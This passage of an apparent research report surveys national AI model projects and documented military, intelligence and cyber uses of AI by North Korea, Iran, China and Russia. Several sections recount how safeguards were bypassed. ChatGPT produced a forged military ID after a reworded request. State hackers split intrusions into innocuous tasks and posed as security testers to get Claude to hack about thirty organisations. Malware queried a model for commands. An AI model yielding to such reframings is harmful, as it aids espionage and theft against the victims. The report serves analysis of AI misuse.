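CNAS includes a project in its index only if an official document commits the government to it and the government contributes something of value, such as money, land or computing time. A minister's praise or a press release about a "strategic partnership" is not enough. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is not public, CNAS judges the project's scale from other signs, such as the hardware or the size of the model. The index starts in December 2022 and leaves out the United States and China.

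Poor countries can meet these low thresholds. The index covered 16 governments in 2023, most of them in wealthy countries, and all ten that joined in the first half of 2026 are from low- or middle-income countries. But CNAS calls the spread "broad but shallow", because 40 per cent of the countries have only one project. Most newcomers are also buying or promising computers. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the 41 new projects in that half-year and data projects another 5 per cent, which leaves about six for models, or slightly more if some projects count in two categories.

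### Two figures for models trained from scratch

In June, CNAS's index counted 21 models that governments have had trained from scratch, or 33 per cent of 63, but CNAS's August article puts the share at about 40 per cent. The most likely explanation is that some projects both train a model from scratch and build on an existing one. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), by a co-author of the index, breaks down the 50 model projects that the index listed in January: 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing model, four did both, and ten didn't disclose their approach. If the June figure leaves out four such mixed projects, adding them gives 25 out of 63, or 40 per cent.

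CNAS doesn't explain the difference, and this solution doesn't account for the article calling 40 per cent "a new high", because the January share was already 42 per cent (21 of 50) with mixed projects included. Without them it was 34 per cent (17 of 50). On either count, the share hardly changed in six months.

The number of projects that disclose nothing about their origins has grown more, from ten in January to 17 by June (63 − 25 − 21), or 21 if the four mixed projects appear in both counts. Any estimate of how good national models are now leaves more unknown than it did at the start of the year.

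### Which countries have a model, and how far the projects have got

CNAS and Chavez name model projects in about two dozen countries.

| Group | Countries with a named model project |
|---|---|
| Under heavy sanctions | None |
| Less-resourced, without such sanctions | Uganda and Egypt; arguably Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam |
| Gulf monarchies | Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |
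| All others | About sixteen, including South Korea, Japan, India, Germany, Poland and Chile |

Few less-resourced governments have built or adapted their own models, and those that have mostly adapt models trained by others. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* cites a separate index in which adapted open models account for nearly 80 per cent of sovereign AI activity in Africa and Central Asia.

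CNAS labels a project "operational" if its service is at least partly available, so publication of weights is a firmer test. Of the 50 model projects in January, 37 had published their weights, 26 under permissive licences and 11 with conditions such as a ban on commercial use. Six had promised to publish, three were closed, and the status of four was unclear. About three quarters had therefore reached this report's second evidence level, possession of weights.

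Publishing a model's weights does not show that anyone uses the model at work. One of the three closed projects, Oman's Moein, is for internal government use, so it may be closer to routine operation than many published models, although outsiders have much less to check.

### How many of the base models were frontier-class

Llama's lead among base models comes from earlier years. It appeared in 14 projects in both January and June. A project can use several models, and in January Mistral's came next with seven uses, followed by Google's Gemma with six, Alibaba's Qwen with five and OpenAI's Whisper, which only transcribes speech, with three. Before 2025, Qwen appeared only in Singapore's SEA-LION. It gained one project in each quarter of 2025, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda, and CNAS has since added one in Egypt. Another Chinese company, 01.AI, helped Kazakhstan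 build AlemLLM.

One model family can include both a very large model and one that runs on a laptop, so judging a base model requires knowing its exact version. That version can be identified for seven of the national models. The test below is whether each base was about as good as the best model available a year before the national model's release. The number before "B" is the size in billions of weights.

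| National model | Release | Base model | Best model a year earlier | Frontier-class base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE (Taiwan) | April 2024 | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | No |
| SEA-LION v2 (Singapore) | Mid-2024 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | No |
| Krikri (Greece) | Early 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| PLLuM (Poland), largest version | February 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | Borderline |
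| K2 Think (UAE) | September 2025 | Qwen2.5 32B | o1-preview | No |
| Sunflower (Uganda) | October 2025 | Qwen 3 32B | o1-preview | Borderline |
| Latam-GPT (Chile) | Early 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | o1 | No |

Poland's base model, Llama 3.1 70B, was roughly level with GPT-4 Turbo in users' blind comparisons but somewhat weaker at coding. Uganda's base model, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, beat o1-preview at competition mathematics but trailed it on graduate-level science. Reasonable people could disagree about whether either model was frontier-class. Llama 3.1 70B is borderline for Poland but does not qualify for Chile, which used it a year later.

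That gives no clear cases, two borderline ones, five failures and 18 unknowns. If the 18 resemble the seven, between none and seven of the 25 projects had a frontier-class base at the time. But the seven are among the best-documented projects, not a random sample, and the others may have used smaller models or, less probably, better ones. Budget doesn't seem to determine whether a project starts from a frontier-class model. Lawfare lists a budget of $52 million for the SEA-LION family, but its second version still started from one of the smallest Llama models, probably because a small model is cheaper to run and Singapore wanted people across the region to use it.

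As of December 2026, at most two of the 25 projects use a base model that meets the standard, plus any older project that a government has since rebuilt on a newer model, as Singapore has done before. This answer is firmer and doesn't depend on knowing the model versions. A base now has to match the best model of December 2025. The other 23 projects had disclosed their bases in data that end that month, when open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months, so none of those bases can meet the standard.

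### Uganda's Sunflower

Uganda is the clearest case of a poor country adapting a recent model. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built Sunflower for the country's 40 or so languages, most of which large developers neglect. China Media Project describes the model as a collaboration between Sunbird and the government. The permanent secretary of Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance unveiled it on 11 October 2025, according to the ministry's *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*.

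Collecting text was the hard part. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes scanning out-of-print books and dictionaries, matching Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse, and transcribing over 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM. To transcribe the shows, the team first had to adapt a speech-recognition model to ten Ugandan languages. After cleaning, they had about 750 million characters of text.

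They trained two versions of Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, on this text. They then used a rank-16 LoRA correction to teach the models to translate and answer questions. A last round of training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced false statements and endless repetition of the same words. The first stage took about eight hours on eight H200s for the larger model and six hours on four for the smaller one, a total of 88 chip-hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Hyperstack charged for an older H100, that would cost $220. H200s cost more, and the figure leaves out failed attempts and the later stages, but any government could clearly afford the computing.

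The team tested translation on 100 English sentences, which professional translators put into each of 31 languages. It scored the models with chrF, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a translation matches the human one, based on the short strings of characters they share. Averaged over translation into and out of English, the unmodified 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.192 and Sunflower scored 0.400. For translation into English alone, Sunflower scored 0.435, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.408 and GPT-4o at 0.354. Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages. A small team produced a better translator for its own languages than the leading companies had, though the lead over Gemini is modest and Sunbird designed the test.

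Sunflower did far worse on knowledge and reasoning. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it averaged 41.7 per cent in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. The original Qwen model got 28.2 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and GPT-4o, by then 17 months old, got 64.8 per cent. So even if the Qwen model counts as frontier-class on tests in English, Sunflower wasn't frontier-class in the languages it was made for. Volunteers also found that it misunderstood slang, invented facts about fictional things and sometimes answered in a related language, such as Acholi instead of Dopadhola.

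It is hard to tell how much Uganda's government contributed. It officially launched the model and may have helped in other ways, but foreign donors paid for at least some of the work. Akera and colleagues credit the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and Canada's International Development Research Centre for the funding. The project counts as a "demonstration" because of the published weights and the volunteers' tests. For it to count as "routine operation", there would have to be evidence that clinics or ministries use the model every week.

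### Nepal, a newcomer without a model

Nepal's entry in the index is presumably the computing centre that the government promised for Syuchatar in its May 2026 budget speech. A project can qualify this early because the speech is an official document that names it, and an appropriation counts as a material contribution if it reaches $2 million. The centre would also be inside the country, as CNAS requires for infrastructure. CNAS classes a project with a public commitment but no open tender as "announced", and such a project reaches no level on this report's scale.

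The speech settled where the computing centre would be, but someone still has to choose a base model, collect Nepali text as Sunbird did for Ugandan languages, and train and test the result. Uganda's team started with languages and data instead, and used twelve chips for less than a working day, so Nepal could probably have a Nepali model long before its computing centre opens. Nepali is also an easier language to start with than most of Uganda's, because far more Nepali text is already online.

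Of the ten newcomers, CNAS links only Egypt to a particular base model. Ghana's project is for computing, and Papua New Guinea has only proposed fine-tuning, in a draft strategy.

### South Korea's A.X K1

Training from scratch is a different kind of undertaking, even for a country with money and engineers. South Korea's government helped fund A.X K1, and SK Telecom obtained the chips itself. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a project of about four months that began with a budget of computing operations:

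1,024 chips × 75 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.84 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is a fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the 2025 American export rule. The team used the total to choose the model's size, 519 billion weights, and the amount of training text, about 10 trillion tokens.

In the first configuration, each chip ran at 95 trillion operations a second instead of the planned 384 trillion because the network between the chips was too slow. The engineers raised the speed to 261 trillion by changing how they divided the model among the chips, then to 302 trillion with lower-precision arithmetic and other improvements. They also added 512 chips to make up for the shortfall. A team that couldn't diagnose the problem would have got less than a third as much training from the same hardware. The run used about 2.6 million chip-hours over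 about 73 days, roughly 30,000 times as many chip-hours as the first stage of Sunflower.

A.X K1 performed well but unevenly. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition it scored 89.8 per cent, slightly ahead of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (88.4) and GLM-4.6 (86.0). On a test of reasoning over long documents it scored 36.0, while both Chinese models scored over 53. In Korean, it came first on one general exam but scored about ten points below both rivals on KoBALT, a test of Korean linguistic knowledge.

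About two thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, so CNAS is surely right that most of them lag far behind the frontier. But its judgement is too sweeping for South Korea, whose A.X K1 scored 8.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier, scored much higher, at roughly 20 per cent, but o1, from December 2024, scored about the same as A.X K1. A.X K1 was therefore roughly a year behind the frontier when it came out, which puts it on the edge of frontier-class.

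South Korea's newer models look stronger, although the evidence again comes from their developers. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes A.X K1's successor, which has 688 billion weights and whose training was planned around 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. It used less text than A.X K1 but improved by more than 30 percentage points on some tests. The company credits better selection of training text, and it had 16 trillion candidate tokens for a run of about 8 trillion. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that another Korean model scored 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for the previous version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than six times its size and one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, scored about the same.

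A less-resourced state couldn't easily follow this path. SK Telecom had universities, a chip designer and several AI companies as partners. When it started its second model, it already had the data pipeline and engineers from its first.

### What the index leaves out

The cheapest way for a poor state to get a frontier-class model is to download a recent one and run it unmodified. Such a project would probably not appear in the index, because it involves no national model to announce and little public spending on one. The index is therefore likely to omit many frontier-class cases and include many that aren't frontier-class. In May 2026, an unmodified GLM or Kimi model was better than any of the seven models in the table above.

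CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Zhipu AI, now better known as Z.ai, offers governments Chinese models together with hardware on their own premises. It lists Kenya, Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that can host AI in this way. CSET cites no contract or usage figures, so Kenya is only a possible case. If a Kenyan ministry does run one of Z.ai's recent GLM models, that model is closer to the frontier than Uganda's official national model.

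CNAS leaves out secret projects because it requires an official document for each entry and drops entries that rest mainly on press reports. An intelligence service that fine-tunes a model for its analysts would not publish the model or the budget, and North Korea keeps most of what it does secret too. The empty row for sanctioned states in the table above is therefore weak evidence that they have no models.

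CNAS updates an entry when a government cancels a project, but its summaries don't include the number of cancellations, so readers can't use them to calculate what share of announced projects produce a working model. The running total is also provisional. The index grew by 45 projects between January and June 2026, but only 41 were new, so CNAS must have added at least four older projects it had missed, and more if it removed any cancelled projects in those months.

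## Recorded military, intelligence and cyber use by less-resourced states

Secret projects don't appear in CNAS's index, so the evidence on military, intelligence and cyber use comes mostly from outsiders: AI companies that ban suspicious accounts, security firms that obtain hackers' files, and analysts who watch state television. They pay a lot of attention to North Korea. By December 2026 they had documented several North Korean uses of rented American models and found good evidence of one hacking group running open-weight models on its own server. No public evidence shows North Korea using its own copy of a frontier-class model in an operation.

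### The chatbot on North Korean television

North Korea has worked on AI since at least 1998, when it produced Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. 38 North, a US research group that monitors North Korea, warned in *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) that secrecy and sanctions make the country's current AI abilities very hard to judge.

In mid-2025 Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang, said the institute wanted to build generative AI based on the Korean language. The Moscow Times (2025) reports from the same interview that North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, and that Kim called sanctions a significant obstacle. A former South Korean diplomat in Moscow says in RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию* that Russia has good mathematicians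 to offer but can't supply advanced chips, because it imports its own.

About fifteen months later, the institute exhibited "Fountain of Wisdom", a chatbot it had developed with the smartphone seller Phurunhanul Trading, at a national IT exhibition in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October 2026. State television broadcast a demonstration on 17 November. 38 North analysed the footage, and New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* quotes the analysis at length. The chatbot answers science and technology questions in Korean and English. A separate program first sorts each question, and in the broadcast it labelled one a "factual knowledge question". 38 North thinks the developers could use this step to screen out forbidden topics.

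A banner at the exhibition described the model as "our style", the usual North Korean phrase for something developed at home. According to Kurir's *SEVERNA KOREJA RAZVILA PRVI ČETBOT SA VEŠTAČKOM INTELIGENCIJOM*, which relays a Reuters report, 38 North thinks the chatbot is more likely an interface to an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody outside North Korea has identified the model. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists other possibilities, including a model that North Korea trained itself and an existing model with a new set of instructions.

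A warning at the bottom of the screen, "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions," is weak evidence that the chatbot uses a foreign base model. A model trained only on approved North Korean science texts would generate little political content, so the developers seem to worry about what theirs learned from other sources. However, a cautious official might have added the warning to any chatbot.

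Fountain of Wisdom is probably not frontier-class. The broadcast didn't show the hardware, but Gemma models are small, and the institute would find a small Qwen easier to run on old chips than a large one. No outsider has queried the chatbot, so the case reaches only the "demonstration" level, and the service is civilian.

The public evidence on weapons is even weaker. RTVI relays a report that in March 2025 Kim Jong Un inspected a reconnaissance drone and attack drones that supposedly used AI, and that he called for AI to have priority in modernising the armed forces. The software would most likely be a small program that recognises objects in camera images. No outsider has examined it, so these drones don't reach even the demonstration level.

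### What Kimsuky had on its server

Kimsuky belongs to North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and steals information from diplomats, soldiers and researchers. Genians spent months studying logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers, develop malware, store stolen data and try out AI software, and published the results in August 2026. The servers held Ollama and GPT4All, which are programs for running AI models. North Korean spellings in the files supported the attribution.

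Some of the traces are much stronger than others. One folder contained a pair of key files that Ollama creates when it is first started, so the hackers had done more than download it. GPT4All had left a database it creates when a user sets up document search. The hackers had also installed Msty, which can run models locally or connect to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They had collected libraries for building AI agents, along with Whisper and a Korean tutorial on using it to transcribe recordings.

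None of this establishes which language models the group ran. Genians points to a file listing models, found in the GPT4All folder. But GPT4All normally fills that file with the models it offers for download, so a name on the list wouldn't prove that anyone had used the model.

The hackers also seem to have been beginners. They had saved Korean blog posts on basic subjects, such as how to call a language model from a program written in C#. Genians says they were still researching and learning, and it found no training data or files produced by fine-tuning.

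The database suggests that someone connected documents to a model, but it doesn't show whether those documents were stolen or whether anyone acted on the answers. The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* goes further and says Kimsuky used its local models to analyse stolen documents and partly automate its attacks. Irish Examiner's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* says only that the tools "could" let operators process documents without sending them to an outside service. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* calls Ollama, GPT4All and Msty "open models", although they are programs for running models.

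Kimsuky probably uses generative AI in real espionage, though perhaps through a different model. Genians found that since early 2026 the group had been sending victims decoy documents that a model appears to have written. Two of them, in English, had creation times of 5:00:04 am on 11 March and 5:00:44 am on 24 March, and their metadata named a software library that generates Word files automatically. The times suggest that a scheduled program created them. Genians also cites emoji and very regular layouts, which are weaker signs because people produce them too. In May 2026 Kaspersky reported what looked like model-written code inside a Kimsuky backdoor. Neither finding connects the documents or the code to the programs on the server.

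### North Korean accounts at American AI companies

AI companies can see much more when North Koreans use a hosted model than when they run one themselves. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, had used OpenAI's models to look up experts on Asian defence, write simple scripts and draft text for phishing emails. OpenAI banned more North Korean accounts a year later. Soon afterwards, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) described a North Korean propaganda video of scholars learning about ChatGPT.

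Kimsuky soon returned to ChatGPT after the bans. According to *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (Lee, 2025), Genians discovered in July 2025 that the group had used ChatGPT to forge a South Korean military ID card for a phishing attack. When Genians' staff asked ChatGPT for such a card, it refused at first but complied after they reworded the request. Claims Journal (2025) adds that the phishing email linked to malware that could extract data from the victim's computer.

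The North Koreans who take remote jobs at Western companies may have gained more from AI than the hackers have. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that these workers had used Claude to invent identities, pass coding tests and do the work at large American technology companies. Some apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without it. North Korea used to train such workers for years, and its training capacity limited how many it could place. If Anthropic is right, a rented model replaced part of that training, which is better evidence that AI can substitute for scarce skill than anything in the Chinese espionage campaign. But the workers' task tolerated mistakes better than hacking does, because an employer who is unhappy with some code asks for it again, while a failed intrusion may alert the target.

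Google reported in November 2025 that hackers it calls UNC4899, a group that overlaps with the cryptocurrency thieves known as TraderTraitor, had used its Gemini models to write code, research exploits and improve their tools.

Other claims rest on opinion. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025), the scholar Park Min-ju calls it "highly likely" that North Korea uses ChatGPT, under supervision, to train hackers, but offers no direct observation. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* quotes South Korean intelligence experts who say they have identified cases of hackers using generative AI to find targets. The claim is plausible, since Microsoft had described something similar. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes AI as a natural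 choice for a government that has long looked for tools with a large effect for their cost.

### Did AI play a part in the Binance theft?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*. Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation". Microsoft reportedly found no role for AI in the theft, but according to Binance, an AI tool was involved at a crucial step.

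That account appears in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). In June an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding assistant downloaded a tampered copy of another program. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned about his job and his colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded a second employee to download a malicious coding assignment. On 20 October they used the second employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two other engineers' machines. One of these machines had permission to deploy software to Binance's servers. Nine days later the hackers used stolen credentials to run the script that emptied the wallets.

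ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the hackers exploited a flaw in the AI tool, and quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". The phrase does not make clear whether the hackers gave instructions to a model or only abused the permissions of the software around it, as they might have with any badly secured office program.

It is also unclear whether the hackers used a model of their own. Nick Carlsen of the investigation firm TRM Labs argues in The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* that TraderTraitor's novel techniques suggest "ample use" of AI. He infers this from the hackers' style, and a very skilled team could have invented the techniques without AI. Google's report makes his view more believable, because Google had caught what seems to be the same group using Gemini a year earlier.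 But Microsoft could still be right that the hackers used no model of their own in this theft. The public evidence doesn't justify counting the theft as a North Korean deployment of AI.

### Iran

In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups used Gemini more than any other state-backed hackers did. They used it to research targets, write phishing messages and get help with coding.

CyberAv3ngers, a group that works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, is known for breaking into industrial controllers at American water utilities in 2023. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that the group's members had asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of such controllers and for help with faulty scripts. The company judged that ChatGPT's answers gave them only small advantages, which they could have got from ordinary tools. OpenAI has a reason to play down the harm, but default passwords are easy to find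 in manuals.

Another Iranian group, MuddyWater, exposed details of its operation by using a rented model. According to Google's November 2025 report, the group asked Gemini for help with custom malware and pasted in a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. This information helped Google disrupt the campaign.

This survey doesn't cover Pakistan, Belarus, Venezuela, Myanmar, Ethiopia or other poor states at war, or defence ministries that run open models. These omissions are not evidence that those governments don't use AI. Google has said that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries used Gemini, but it described only Iran, China, North Korea and Russia in detail, so the rest may well include other less-resourced states.

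### What better-resourced states have done

China and Russia have far more engineers and money than North Korea, so their cases give an idea of what a state can do when it isn't short of either.

The Chinese intelligence tool ChatBIT is the best-known military use of an open-weight model. Researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described it in a June 2024 paper, which Reuters reported on that November. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help with operational decisions. They claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. ChatBIT wasn't frontier-class, because its base model was much weaker than GPT-4, which was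 already fifteen months old. The paper is evidence that the researchers had the weights and tested the result. Any less-resourced state with a competent university could repeat the experiment.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that had reached Ukrainian officials by email. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group within Russian military intelligence. LAMEHUG contained written instructions, which it sent over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a modest Alibaba model for programming. The model returned Windows commands for listing the computer's hardware and network connections and for copying documents, and the malware ran them. These newly generated commands may be harder for antivirus software to recognise than the fixed set that most malware contains.

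An administrator could have written those commands in a few minutes, so the hackers probably used the model for concealment or practice more than for its skill. LAMEHUG's model was open-weight, but the hackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could have blocked their access.

The Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the clearest case of a state's hackers using a frontier-class model for a capability that a weaker model couldn't have provided. They used Claude to target about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. To get round Claude's safeguards, they divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. People made only four to six decisions in each intrusion, such as approving the use of stolen passwords.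 Most of the hacking tools were free and publicly available, so the campaign's advantage came mainly from the model and the software that directed it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Model and how the user got it | Source | Evidence level | Frontier-class? | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: science chatbot, 2026 | Unknown, probably a downloaded Gemma or Qwen | New Atlas, quoting 38 North | Demonstration (civilian) | Probably not | No |
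| North Korea: drones, 2025 | Unknown | RTVI | Below demonstration | Almost certainly not | No |
| North Korea: Kimsuky's document search and experiments, 2026 | Unknown, downloaded | Genians | Possession of weights, probable | Probably not | No |
| North Korea: forged military ID, 2025 | ChatGPT, by account | Lee | Intelligence use | Yes | No |
| North Korea: remote workers, 2025 | Claude, by account | Anthropic | Routine operation | Yes | Partly |
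| North Korea: code and exploit research, 2025 | Gemini, by account | Google | Use in cyber operations | Probably | Probably, for exploits |
| Iran: CyberAv3ngers, 2024 | ChatGPT, by account | OpenAI | Military use, for research | Probably | No |
| Iran: MuddyWater, 2025 | Gemini, by account | Google | Intelligence use | Probably | Partly |
| China: ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama-2-13b, downloaded | Reuters | Demonstration | No | No |
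| Russia: LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, hosted by Hugging Face | CERT-UA | Intelligence use | Borderline for coding, otherwise no | No |
| China: espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, by account | Anthropic | Intelligence use | Yes | Yes, at the time |

All the North Korean and Iranian users who had or probably had a frontier-class model rented it from an American company. The North Koreans who seem to have downloaded weights probably had a much weaker model.

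### Which tasks needed a frontier-class model

Most of these tasks didn't need a frontier-class model. A forger with ordinary image-editing software could have made the military ID, and Kimsuky could search documents with a model that fits on one graphics card. The hackers probably chose ChatGPT because it was good, cheap and already running.

A weak model could have polished the remote workers' emails, but the workers also had to pass technical interviews and satisfy employers for months. In 2025, more of them would have lost their jobs if they had used a clearly weaker model. By late 2026, several open-weight models could do much of the coding these jobs required, and Anthropic would not have seen the workers' requests to them.

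When Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in September 2025, only a few closed models could have done the work. By the summer of 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well in UK AISI's hacking tests as Claude models released after the campaign. A state could therefore probably attempt the same kind of campaign today with a model on its own server, if it had people to direct the model and check its claims. TraderTraitor very likely has such people, while Kimsuky's saved tutorials suggest that at least some of its staff are still learning.

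A better model clearly helps find new flaws in well-defended software. UNC4899's research into exploits is the only North Korean case that suggests this kind of use, and Google didn't report that Gemini had produced a working exploit for the group.

### Why hosted models dominate the evidence

A provider that suspects an account of misuse can read its conversations going back months, check its payment details and IP addresses, and compare all of this with other accounts. If hackers run a model themselves, investigators have to rely on captured computers, defectors, their own spying or the hackers' mistakes.

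Kimsuky made the mistake of experimenting with AI on servers that also controlled its malware. Genians, a security firm, was already studying those servers. If the group had kept its models on a machine unconnected to its attacks, Genians would probably have found no sign of them. The dangerous cases may also be the least visible, since a unit that can run a large model well is likely to be careful about where it does so.

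A calculation with invented rates shows how much this could matter. The table lists six North Korean and Iranian cases of hacking or covert work, five with a rented model and one with downloaded models. Suppose that one in four such uses of a rented model eventually becomes public, but only one in forty uses of a downloaded model. The five cases would then imply about 20 actual uses (5 ÷ 0.25), and the single case about 40 (1 ÷ 0.025). Use of downloaded models would be twice as common as use of rented ones, even though it accounts for only one of the six known cases. A single case is far too few for a real estimate, and the true rates could be very different, but the proportions in the table don't show which kind of use is more common.

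Politics also affects which cases become public. American companies have more reason to name North Korean and Iranian hackers than to embarrass a friendly government. Many governments also break no rules when they rent a model. If a Ghanaian intelligence office paid for an account and used it to summarise reports, the provider would have no reason to ban the account and would not publish the customer's name. Chinese providers publish little about misuse of their services, so a state that uses DeepSeek's online service is less likely to appear in a public report than one that uses ChatGPT.

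Reports can also overstate the use of AI. Security firms sell protection, and a report about AI gets more attention than another report about phishing. Analysts sometimes infer AI use from tidy formatting, fluent English or unusually fast work, all of which skilled people can produce themselves. Press accounts of Kimsuky's server were more dramatic than Genians' report.

Cases also take months to become public. Anthropic published its findings on the Chinese campaign two months after detecting it, and Kimsuky's decoys from March 2026 appeared in a report in August. Hackers who began using Kimi K3 when its weights came out in late July 2026 might easily have gone unnoticed until the end of the year.

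## Estimating the rate of such deployments

By December 2026 the public record contained no confirmed case of a less-resourced state using its own copy of a frontier-class model in military or intelligence operations. How much can be inferred from this absence depends on how quickly governments usually adopt such technologies and how often outsiders notice when they do.

### How earlier technologies spread

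Armed drones spread slowly at first. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) traced their spread from 1994 to 2019. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had them, and Britain had bought its own from the United States. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, 11 of them from China, according to ThePrint's summary of research that *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) also drew on. That makes 21 countries, but *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz) puts the total at 18, so the figure for 2019 is between 18 and 21.

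When China began selling drones, it also changed who got them. Until 2010, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to get them. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to get them, because China would sell to governments that other suppliers refused.

Turkey then sped up the spread of armed drones again. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counts states with large, reusable armed drones, but not those with only one-way attack drones. It counted 26 in May 2022 (*Armed drones proliferation update*, 2022) and 48 in March 2025, in an article republished by Salisbury CND, a local peace group. Turkey has supplied 23 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025). The newest operators include Rwanda, Kenya and the Maldives (Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation*, 2025).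 These states would have struggled to design such an aircraft themselves. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) shows a similar jump in Africa, where transfers of military drones rose from about two a year before 2020 to nearly 13 a year afterwards.

Commercial spyware reached even more governments. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) lists 74 that contracted with companies for spyware or phone-forensics tools between 2011 and 2023, including Ghana, Uganda, Togo and Madagascar. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which also uses classified sources, put the number of countries that had bought spyware at more than 80 in 2023 (The Record, *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*) and at around 100 in April 2026 (SOFX, *NCSC CEO Warns "Cybersecurity Naivety" Must End*, 2026).

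A government that wants a military cyber unit has to build one. *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020) examines how armed forces adopt such units and put them into practice. Its dataset covers the 172 UN members with active armed forces and counts a unit when sources identify a military organisation responsible for cyberspace operations. Ten states had one in 2007 and 61 had one in 2018. Fewer have used the capability abroad. According to 2020 figures cited in *International Cyber Operations* (Kastelic, 2023), over a quarter of UN members could conduct cyber operations against foreign networks, and 33 states had done so since 2005.

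| What the count covers | Period | Change in number of states | New states per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones, before China sold them | 1994–2010 | 0 to 3 | 0.2 |
| Armed drones, with China selling | 2011–2019 | 3 to about 21 | 2 |
| Armed drones, with Turkey as main seller | May 2022–March 2025 | 26 to 48 | 8 |
| Spyware or phone forensics | 2011–2023 | At least 74 buyers | 6 |
| Military cyber units | 2007–2018 | 10 to 61 | 5 |
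| Cyber operations against foreign networks | 2005–2020 | 33 users | 2 |

The number of new drone owners per year rose about tenfold once China began selling, and about fourfold again when Turkey became the main supplier. Ready-made products probably don't explain the whole increase, because Turkish drones also got a lot of good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and Turkey delivered quickly. But a comparison of spyware and cyber operations also suggests that more governments acquire a capability when they can buy it ready-made. About three times as many governments a year bought a hacking tool as carried out cyber operations abroad, although many of the buyers wanted to use it against their own citizens.

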